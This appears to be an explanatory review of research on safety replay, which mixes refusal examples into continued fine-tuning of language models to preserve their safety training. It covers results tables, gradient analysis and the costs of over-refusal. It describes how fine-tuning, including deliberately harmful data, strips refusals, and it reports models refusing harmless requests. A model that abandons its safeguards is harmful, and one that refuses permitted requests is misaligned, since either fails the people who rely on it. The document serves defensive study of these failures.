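# Choosing which safety examples to replay during continued fine-tuning

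## What safety replay is and what there is to choose

Safety replay is a way to keep a language model safe during further training. Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, a stage researchers call alignment. Other people then fine-tune these models, which means training them further on new data such as code, maths problems or customer conversations. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Replay counters this by mixing some safety examples into the new data, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. Good safety examples are expensive to write and check, and too many make a model refuse harmless requests, so the choice of examples matters.

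### Fine-tuning and what it can undo

Fine-tuning starts from a model with parameters $\theta$ and a dataset of prompts $x_i$ with desired answers $y_i$. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which makes the desired answers more probable. Nothing in this formula refers to refusals. If refusing depends on some of the same parameters as the new task, it changes as a side effect.

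Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Many researchers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. LoRA uses fewer computing resources and limits how much training can change the model.

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). A single pass over Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions, raised the share of answers graded 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, did slightly less damage.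 Safety was consistently more vulnerable in malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than in other categories, which suggests that a replay set might do well to favour some harms over others.

Later models can lose their safety training even faster. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised this rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

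Erosion isn't inevitable, though. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly from 15.96% to 4.62% by changing only the learning rate, batch size and similar settings. A third instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no erosion. How much damage replay has to prevent therefore depends on the training recipe and the task data, so two selection methods are comparable only if they were tested with the same recipe and data.

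### Replay and random mixing

Replay predates chat models and comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) describes replay's central feature as a memory of past examples, interleaved with training on the current one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to alignment, treating safety as the first task, the user's data as the second, and the lost refusals as forgetting.

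The safety pool is the full collection of safety examples, and the replay set is the part of it used in training. The replay budget is the size of that set, given as a number of examples or as a share of the task data. Alssum and colleagues use a budget of 5%, for instance 250 safety examples beside 5,000 maths problems. The simplest policy is random mixing, which draws the replay set uniformly from the pool and trains on it with the ordinary loss. It is the baseline that more complex selection methods have to beat.

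Random mixing goes back to Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 random questions from a collection, released by Anthropic, of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained three models with LoRA. Harmfulness fell with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

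The main model in this experiment, LLaMA 7B, had no safety training to lose, so the mixed-in examples taught it to refuse for the first time, which is not strictly replay. Qi and colleagues tested an already aligned model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it on Alpaca with the same safety data mixed in. The share of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% with no safety examples to 21.8% with 250 and 19.7% with 500, but was 22.1% with 1,000. Before fine-tuning, it was 5.5%. Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training method, since the original model had learned safety through reinforcement learning from human feedback and not from written refusals alone. The additional randomly drawn examples may also have mostly repeated what the first 250 had taught. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the second is the one that makes selecting examples worth trying.

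Bianchi and colleagues also found that the phrasing of an example matters. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house").

Later papers have reused their pool. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, count 2,483 pairs in it and use random draws from it as their baseline. Kim and colleagues use the same release for their continual-learning comparisons. The pool's requests come from one source and its responses from one model, so any narrowness in it affects several experiments that look independent.

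### What one training step does to a safety example

A little calculus shows why some examples might protect more than others. Write $g_T$ for the gradient of the task loss, meaning the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and $g_s$ for the gradient of the loss on a safety example $s$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_T$. To first order, the loss on the safety example changes by

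$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\, g_s \cdot g_T .$$

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) states this for any earlier task, with an error of order $\eta^2$. The task step lowers the safety loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. Riemer and colleagues call the first case transfer and the second interference.

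Replay adds the example's own gradient to the step, with some weight $\lambda$:

$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\left(g_s \cdot g_T + \lambda \lVert g_s\rVert^2\right).$$

The new term is a squared length, so it always pushes the loss on that example down. For example, if $\eta = 0.1$, $g_s \cdot g_T = -2$, $\lVert g_s\rVert^2 = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the task step alone would raise the safety loss by 0.2, but the combined step would lower it by 0.1.

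But protecting the replayed prompt itself is of little use. What matters is some other harmful prompt $h$ that a user will type later and that no replay set contains. For that prompt,

$$\Delta L_h \approx -\eta\left(g_h \cdot g_T + \lambda\, g_h \cdot g_s\right),$$

and the last product decides whether replaying $s$ does any good. A valuable example is one whose gradient lines up with those of many unseen harmful prompts, above all the ones that the task is damaging. The same expression accounts for over-refusal. Let $h$ be a harmless request that sounds dangerous, paired with a helpful answer: if $g_h \cdot g_s$ is negative, each replayed refusal makes that answer less likely.

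Nobody can compute these products for every future prompt, so selection methods use substitutes. Some methods choose examples by response type and harm category, to test whether refusals spread across many harms work better than a random sample. Others choose the safety examples whose embeddings are closest to the task data, to test whether protection works best near the new task, or those whose gradients oppose the task gradient, where the formula predicts damage. Bilevel selection and influence scores more directly learn or estimate how much training on each example improves a separate objective. Another method picks the examples on which an aligned and a misaligned model disagree most, to test whether that disagreement identifies useful data. Designers also need to know how few examples are enough, how many should be refusals and how many should be harmless requests with helpful answers,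 and whether to train on written answers or on the original model's output scores.

Influence scores often use the same inner product. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which traces how the loss on a test example changes whenever training uses a given example. Its practical version sums gradient inner products over saved model checkpoints. Using only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

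If alignment has already driven the safety loss to its minimum, $g_s$ is zero and the first-order formula predicts no damage. Damage can still occur, and Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The damage then depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the model's output probabilities change along certain directions. The curvature of the task loss can steer training into those directions even if the first step avoids them. In their theory, the lower bound on the damage grows with the fourth power of training time early on. The theory assumes an idealised starting model, but even without that assumption, a gradient measured once before training may miss conflicts that appear later.

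Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety and still got an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Conflict made the erosion of safety worse but was not necessary for it. Because they were choosing task examples, the result leaves open whether conflict is a good guide for choosing which safety examples to replay.

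### Three settings and three moments

Experiments on replay differ in whether the new data is benign or partly harmful. With benign data, as in the Alpaca runs above, the risk is that the model forgets its safety training. If the data also includes harmful requests with harmful answers, those examples teach the opposite of the replay set. Alssum and colleagues tested both settings on LLaMA2-7B. After fine-tuning on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the attack success rate was 6.2% with clean data and 78.3% when a tenth of the data was harmful. They also tested A-GEM, which stores safety examples but does not train on them. Whenever the task gradient has a negative inner product with the stored examples' gradient, A-GEM removes the conflicting component from the step. With A-GEM, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on maths problems was 0.9% with clean data and 16.6% with harmful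 data mixed in. A ranking of methods based on benign data can easily fail to hold when some of the data is harmful.

In the third setting, narrow training causes broad misalignment. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Betley and colleagues (2025) for the finding that misalignment can generalise beyond a narrow fine-tuning task. In the standard example, a model learns to write insecure code and then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Replay here has to preserve much more than refusal, so a set of refusals that works for fine-tuning on Alpaca may help little.

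Timing also matters. A survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), sorts defences by whether they act at the alignment stage, during fine-tuning or afterwards, but doesn't identify which type works best against which attack. In the threat model of *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a developer who curates alignment data beforehand has to choose it without seeing the user's data or knowing how much of it is harmful. Replay happens during fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) places Bianchi and colleagues' data mixing at this stage, and *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a benchmarking toolkit, does the same for periodic mixing of alignment data. If the same party holds the safety pool and the task data, it can match the safety examples to the task.

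Repair trains the model on safety examples after fine-tuning has done the damage, when no task gradient opposes them, and it can take very few examples. Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% with 10 safety examples after a 100-example benign run, and found that 50 sufficed after a 5,000-example run. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, mixing 250 safety examples into training still left more than a fifth of answers at the worst grade. The models and judges differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the number of examples needed for repair is clearly a poor guide to the number needed for replay.

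### Reading the results

Attack success rate depends on the judge that decides which responses are unsafe. Kim and colleagues describe two judges. A keyword matcher counts a response as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, so an apology followed by instructions would pass. Their GPT-4 judge grades responses from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as unsafe. A harmfulness score averages the grades instead, but the scale varies between papers. Qi and colleagues use 1 to 5, while Bianchi and colleagues trained a model to score responses from 0 to 4. A score of 1 is therefore the best possible result on the first scale but a quarter of the way to the worst on the second.

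These measures don't detect a model that refuses everything, which would have an attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Researchers measure it on requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds, using test sets like XSTest and OR-Bench. Win rate measures general helpfulness as the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

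Helpfulness scores can miss over-refusal completely. In experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, the win rate was 30.2% without safety data and 33.0% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the noise. Yet the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Task accuracy can miss over-refusal too. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) scores models on code, German summaries and science questions. Such tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so the paper measures over-refusal separately.

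Alssum and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning on maths data, a tenth of it harmful, gave 76.7% attack success and 1.3% over-refusal, with 22.4% of test problems solved. Lisa, a defence that also trains on extra safety data, cut attack success to 1.8%, but over-refusal rose to 18.0% and the share of problems solved fell to 20.0%. Most people would accept that trade. But if a selection method lowers attack success by further increasing over-refusal and reducing the share of problems solved, it has not found better examples than random mixing.

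## Choosing refusals and covering harm categories

Pham and colleagues found that the safety pool Bianchi and colleagues released contains refusals of harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless questions, and even some needless refusals. These examples aren't interchangeable, which weakens the case for mixing them in at random. Pham and colleagues tested two changes to random mixing: using only the refusals of harmful requests, and spreading the replay budget evenly over different kinds of harm. They call the combination behaviour-aware sampling.

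### Four types of safety example

Pham and colleagues sorted the pool with WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a request is harmful and whether the response refuses it. This gives four types:

- **T1**, a harmful request with a safe refusal, also called a refusal example. "Outline steps to steal from Starbucks" gets an apology, a sentence on why stealing is wrong and a suggestion to look for legal alternatives.
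- **T2**, a harmful request with a safe answer that engages with it. "Research religions with customs considered intolerable to others" gets a short list of controversial practices and a reminder to respect other people's beliefs.
- **T3**, a harmless request with a needless refusal. "Research the laws regarding store robberies in Kentucky" gets a warning that robbery is a serious crime, and no research.
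- **T4**, a harmless request with a helpful answer, also called a benign-compliance example. "Demonstrate how to cook something" gets a cheerful question about what the user would like to cook.

To compare the types, Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of a single type to the fine-tuning data, trained a model and measured its harmfulness. They repeated this for ten random draws. Adding T1 examples consistently produced the safest models. Helpfulness stayed about the same whichever type they added. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without numbers.

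The T1 sets also differ from the others in their requests, though. The Starbucks request is plainly criminal, while the T2 request about religions could come from a student writing an essay. Fifty T1 examples therefore contain both more refusals and more requests that are clearly dangerous, and this test doesn't show which helps. A cleaner experiment would keep the requests fixed and change only the responses.

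The scoring may also favour refusals. Pham and colleagues measured harmfulness with Bianchi and colleagues' 0-to-4 grader, which was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful output. Bianchi and colleagues warn that it often misclassifies helpfulness as harm. A model that learns to engage carefully with a borderline request could therefore score worse than one that declines, even if both answers are safe. When Bianchi and colleagues retrained the grader with 2,000 ordinary helpful examples labelled harmless, their safety results kept the same pattern, so the bias probably doesn't explain everything. But it matters most when comparing refusal with engagement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses separate judges for harmfulness and compliance, which would help with that comparison.

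### Three ways to cover the harm categories

The pool has no labels for harm categories, so Pham and colleagues prompted a language model to add them. They took the category definitions from BeaverTails, a dataset of 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 14 harm categories. An example can belong to more than one category.

*Stratified sampling* draws the same number of examples at random from each category. Random mixing reproduces the proportions of the pool, so it can miss rare harms at small budgets. For example, a category that makes up 2% of the pool has about a 36% chance of being absent from a random set of 50.

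*Prototypical sampling* looks for the most typical examples of each category. It turns every example $d$ into a vector $E(d)$ with Sentence-BERT, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. For a category $c$ with examples $D_c$, it computes the average vector, or centroid,

$$\bar{v}_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{d \in D_c} E(d),$$

and scores each candidate $x$ by its cosine similarity to that centroid:

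$$s(c, x) = \cos\big(E(x), \bar{v}_c\big).$$

The replay set consists of the $k$ highest-scoring examples in every category.

*Cosine-similarity sampling*, or Cossim, avoids labelling the pool. For each category, it takes a reference set $B_c$ of BeaverTails pairs that carry only that label, and scores a candidate by its average similarity to them:

$$s(c, x) = \frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{b \in B_c} \cos\big(E(b), E(x)\big).$$

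Each candidate goes to the category where it scores highest, and the top $k$ in each category form the replay set. The reference pairs may contain harmful answers, but the model never trains on them.

These two formulas are similar. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine equals the inner product of $E(x)$ with the mean of the reference vectors. Within a category, Cossim therefore ranks candidates as a centroid method would, but with a centroid computed from BeaverTails instead of the pool. Both methods prefer typical examples of a harm, which may be near-duplicates of one another. They ensure variety between categories but not within them, unlike determinant-based methods, which score a whole set higher when it is more spread out.

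All three methods also have a refusal-only version, which restricts the candidates to T1 examples before applying the same procedure.

### The main results

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA for three passes over 20,000 Alpaca examples, adding 50 to 1,000 examples from the safety pool. They cite the base model rather than the chat version, so there was little earlier safety training to preserve, as in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment.

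The results for random mixing are averages over ten random draws, and the stratified results are also averages over several runs. The prototypical and Cossim methods always choose the same set, so the paper reports one result for each, without an error estimate.

The harmfulness score comes from 700 harmful BeaverTails prompts. With no safety data it is 2.37 on the 0 to 4 scale.

| Harmfulness score (0–4) by budget | Random mixing | Stratified | Stratified refusals | Prototypical refusals | Cossim refusals |
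|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
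| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The second measure is the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts that includes versions strengthened with known attack techniques. A separate classifier, MD-Judge, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The paper's estimate of the rate without any safety data is 58%.

| Attack success rate (%) by budget | Random mixing | Stratified | Stratified refusals | Prototypical refusals | Cossim refusals |
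|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 ± 2.5 | 49.5 ± 1.8 | 46.9 ± 1.6 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| 100 | 38.7 ± 3.3 | 37.1 ± 4.5 | 31.4 ± 4.1 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| 150 | 27.4 ± 3.7 | 23.4 ± 1.1 | 20.4 ± 3.0 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| 250 | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 13.3 ± 1.9 | 11.9 ± 1.5 | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| 350 | 10.5 ± 1.4 | 10.7 ± 0.8 | 9.8 ± 1.0 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 0.6 | 7.8 ± 0.9 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 ± 0.9 | 6.4 ± 0.6 | 6.3 ± 0.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

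With 150 safety examples, random mixing lowers harmfulness from 2.37 to 1.48, stratified sampling to 1.32 and stratified refusals to 1.19. So most of the improvement comes from adding the safety examples, and a smaller part from choosing them well. The three methods rank in the same order by attack success rate.

The single-run results are erratic. Going from 100 to 150 Cossim refusals made the model slightly worse on both measures, and going from 250 to 350 prototypical refusals raised attack success from 13.1% to 15.2%. Differences of this size between selection methods don't justify preferring one method. The evidence is best for stratified refusals because their results are averaged over repeated runs.

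### How many random examples a selected one is worth

Percentage reductions in a harm score are hard to interpret. A more practical measure is the number of randomly drawn examples that would give the same score as the selected set. Linear interpolation between the tested budgets gives an estimate. With 150 stratified refusals the score is 1.19, which lies between the random scores for 150 examples (1.48) and 250 examples (0.95):

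$$n = 150 + 100 \times \frac{1.48 - 1.19}{1.48 - 0.95} \approx 205.$$

The attack success rates give 204, even though they come from different prompts and a different judge. The estimate is still rough, because varying the selected score across its ± 0.14 range moves it between 178 and 231, without counting the error in the random scores.

At other small budgets, the same calculation on the harmfulness scores makes 50 stratified refusals worth about 64 random examples, 100 worth 135 and 250 worth 325. Each selected example is therefore worth roughly 1.3 random ones, which is a modest saving. At every budget tested, moving up to the next size of random set helped more than selecting examples did. With 1,000 random examples, the harmfulness score is 0.57, well below the 0.80 achieved with 250 selected refusals.

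A factor of 1.3 could also arise if only T1 examples contribute anything and they make up about three quarters of the pool. A random set of 205 would then contain about 150 refusals, the same number as the selected set, so the two would perform equally well. Bianchi and colleagues describe most of the pool's responses as rejections, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm the exact share. If this explanation is right, selection saves data mainly by leaving out examples that do nothing, and the gain would shrink in a pool that contained only refusals.

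The advantage fades as the budget grows. Stratified refusals lead random mixing by 0.29 points at 150 examples, 0.15 at 250 and only 0.03 at both 350 and 500. Whether a gap is larger than chance depends on the error in both results. If the runs are independent, the error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two reported errors. By this standard the gaps at 50, 100 and 150 are larger than the error on both measures. At 250, the gap in harmfulness just exceeds its error and the gap in attack success doesn't. From 350 upwards every gap lies within the error, including the 0.04 difference at 1,000.

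Some of this convergence is unavoidable. A set of 1,000 examples is 40% of the pool of 2,483, so any two methods will pick many of the same ones. Random mixing is also close to its best score at that size, since doubling the set from 500 to 1,000 only lowers harmfulness from 0.64 to 0.57.

### The 41% headline

The paper's abstract reports that harmfulness fell by up to 41% with 0.05% more training data. The reduction matches the result for 100 Cossim refusals, which lowered the score from 2.37 to 1.39. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000. An increase of 0.05% would be ten examples, fewer than the number of harm categories, so it looks like a misplaced decimal point. The conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), repeats the 0.05% figure.

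The 41% reduction in harmfulness is relative to training with no safety data. Adding 100 random safety examples already reduces harmfulness by 22%, so choosing the examples adds 19 percentage points. The 41% also comes from a single run of a method that did worse with 150 examples than with 100. Stratified refusals reduced harmfulness by 33% with 100 examples, averaged over several runs.

### Other models and another safety pool

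Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison between random mixing and stratified refusals on four more models, with 50 and 100 examples. Two of the models, Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen2.5 Instruct, had already been through instruction training that included safety, so the experiment is a proper test of replay.

| Harmfulness score (0–4) | 50 random | 50 stratified refusals | 100 random | 100 stratified refusals |
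|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.09 ± 0.05 | 2.00 ± 0.04 | 1.80 ± 0.08 | 1.57 ± 0.08 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 1.28 ± 0.11 | 1.14 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1.47 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.07 | 1.09 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.21 ± 0.09 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

Stratified refusals outperformed random examples in all eight comparisons, and only the gap for Mistral at 100 examples falls within the combined error. By interpolation, 50 selected refusals work as well as 66 to 71 random examples on these models, similar to the 64 on Llama 2. In all four cases, 100 random examples outperformed 50 selected ones. The benefit seems to extend to models with earlier safety training, at least for small budgets.

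The test on a second safety pool is harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues took BeaverTails pairs with unsafe answers and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, replace each answer with a refusal, producing about 3,000 T1 examples. As a baseline, they drew at random from the BeaverTails pairs with safe answers, which include all four types. The rewritten refusals gave a lower attack success rate than the baseline at every budget, but the paper again shows this only in a chart.

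This test changed the type of response, the requests and the model that wrote the responses all at once. The baseline may also have been unusually weak. *DataRx* (2026), which proposes a different way to sample safety data, mixed BeaverTails safety examples into fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding more of this data made the models less safe, and the paper suggests low-quality or noisy examples as the cause. Replacing such examples with clean refusals from a better model could help even if refusing had no special advantage.

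### Does category coverage matter?

Pham and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their statement that categorical diversity is "crucial" for generalising to new harmful requests. Without the refusal filter, stratified sampling beats random mixing on both measures by more than the combined error only at 150 examples. At 50 and 100 the two are nearly identical, and at 350 random mixing has a slightly lower attack success rate. The refusal filter has a clearer effect at 100 examples, where adding it lowers the stratified score from 1.82 to 1.59. The results tables don't include refusals drawn at random regardless of category, so they don't show whether stratification adds anything once the set contains only refusals.

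The harmfulness test also favours category-based selection, because its 700 prompts come from the same 14 BeaverTails categories that guided the selection. A replay set that evenly covers these categories matches the test by design. This match can't be the whole explanation, because stratified refusals show a similar advantage on SALAD-Bench, which wasn't used for the selection.

Other work suggests that the effects of safety training extend well beyond the harms it covers. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a Mistral 7B model that they had trained only to be helpful and that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful test prompts. They then trained it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples either covered many harms or came from a single category (harassment or illegal acts).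 They also removed examples that overlapped with certain other categories, such as weapons. Even the worst single-category model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model, and the models with broad coverage were safer still.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of selection, which uses reference models to pick out individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the user's data. When the researchers left privacy harms out of the reference training and put them into the user's data, the method still kept the model much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did.

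Missing a harm category is probably not disastrous, because much of what a model learns from refusing one harm applies to others. Covering more categories still helps, and it may matter most when the pool of examples is narrow. With another safety dataset, Aegis, *DataRx* found that a few examples sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that limited coverage made the models overfit to particular risks.

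Qi and colleagues found that the damage varied across harm categories, so covering them equally may not be best, but Pham and colleagues tested only equal shares.

### Why refusals might work best

Pham and colleagues suggest that refusals give a clear signal that helps a model recognise harmful intent and decline, though they say this mechanism is unverified. Other researchers have proposed several more specific explanations.

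One concerns the first few words of a response. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to comply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that existing safety training acts mostly on these opening tokens, and proposes a training loss that protects them during fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning does seem to do its damage in these tokens. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), it cut the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. A T1 example trains exactly these tokens, while a T2 answer usually begins like any other answer and so does little to restore refusal openings.

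Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured how strongly different responses push a model to change during training. They gave Llama-3-8B the same four harmful prompts with different target responses and computed the gradient at the model's output layer. The gradient's length was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 for natural responses written for each prompt. In a separate training run, the model learned within about 100 steps to give the fixed refusal almost word for word, even for harmful prompts outside the training data.

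This helps explain why a small number of refusals can be so effective. If every harmful prompt has nearly the same target response, the gradients for different prompts share a large component, and what the model learns from one prompt carries over to the rest. When the responses differ from prompt to prompt, the gradients have less in common, so 50 examples may be too few.

But a model can also quickly lose behavior that it learned quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions with no safety data. For Llama-3-8B, they compared three kinds of response to the same harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of test answers that a judge graded 3 or higher on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful).

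| Response used in training | After safety training | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| The instruct model's own answer | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Answer that analyses why the request is harmful | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Each row uses the same requests, so this tests response type better than adding 50 examples of each type from a mixed pool. Answers that explained the harm produced safer models immediately than the other two kinds, and their effect lasted longer, although all three kinds lost much of their effect. How long the effect lasts matters most for a model that someone will fine-tune again without a replay set.

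This is consistent with the finding that T1 examples work best. The Starbucks refusal contains an apology, a reason and an alternative, so it is closer to the second and third rows than to a fixed refusal. The pool's refusals often combine a refusal statement with a rationale. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the two by training on the statement alone, the rationale alone or both together. Applying the same split to a replay set would show which part provides the protection.

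Refusal examples might also help by stabilising the model's internal representation of refusal. Subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. Strengthening the hidden state along this direction makes a model refuse, and removing the direction makes it comply. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the direction drifts during fine-tuning, most sharply early in training. Penalising changes along the original direction reduced the loss of safety, and worked better when the training data included about 1,000 safety examples. This evidence is indirect, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado consider it unclear whether preserving the refusal representation leads to safer behaviour after fine-tuning.

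Finally, refusals may have an advantage only when the budget is small, because a model may need many more examples to learn how much it can safely say than to learn to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, which resembles T2 more than T1. In controlled experiments, these models were more helpful than models trained to refuse and at least as safe in every harm category. But OpenAI used a full safety-training programme, rather than adding a few dozen examples to someone else's data.

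### What selection does to over-refusal

Saving examples has little value in itself if new ones cost almost nothing. Pham and colleagues paid about $0.70 for GPT-4o mini to write roughly 3,000 refusals, so the 55 examples saved at a budget of 150 are worth about one cent. Human review costs far more, but the stronger argument for a small replay set is that large ones make models refuse harmless requests.

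Pham and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, again using WildGuard to identify refusals. As they added safety examples, over-refusal rose noticeably and the improvements in safety got smaller. They conclude that a small, well-chosen set is better than a large one. The results appear only as charts, which don't allow an exact comparison between selected and random sets that are equally safe.

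That comparison could go either way. If T1 examples make up about three quarters of the pool, 205 random examples contain about as many refusals as the 150 selected ones, plus about 55 examples of other types. Leaving out the T3 examples, which teach the model to refuse harmless requests, should reduce over-refusal, but leaving out the T4 examples, which teach it to answer them, should increase it. The result depends on how many of each there are and on how closely the harmless requests resemble dangerous ones.

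That resemblance matters because models often react to individual words. *XSTest* (2023) attributes over-refusal to overfitting on particular words, so that "kill" triggers a refusal even when the user is asking about a computer process. Bianchi and colleagues speculate that their own models became over-cautious partly because the training data had too few harmless requests of this sort. Replaying only refusals leaves out even the few that the pool contains. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequential fine-tuning experiments, training on written safety examples reduced attack success the most but also led to the most over-refusal.

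## Choosing examples similar to the new task

A selection method could compare each safety example with the new task data, usually by representation similarity, which is the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors. The replay set would then depend on whether the model is about to learn maths, code or film reviews, unlike a set that covers every harm category equally.

Researchers disagree about whether to choose safety examples similar to the new task. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang et al., 2025) found that dissimilar examples protect a model for longer. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) found that dissimilar examples protect it poorly and that similar ones do much better.

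Timing may explain both results. Hsiung and colleagues chose data for a model's original safety training, while Chen and colleagues chose data to replay during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably changes a model most on texts that resemble the task data, so refusals learned from such texts may be the first to disappear and therefore the ones that most need refreshing. But the experiments used different safety pools, kinds of task data and definitions of similarity, which could also explain the results.

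### Dissimilar examples in the original safety training

Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca, a harmless dataset, into 20 clusters by representation and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". This damaged safety more than training on 100 Alpaca examples picked because they resembled harmful data. The researchers suspected that harmless examples do the most damage when they resemble a model's original safety data.

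Companies rarely publish that data, so Hsiung and colleagues aligned four base models themselves: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion. They mixed 52,000 ordinary conversations with examples from a safety pool of 7,774 harmful BeaverTails prompts, each paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's response. For every safety example $s$, they computed its average similarity to the task data $D_T$:

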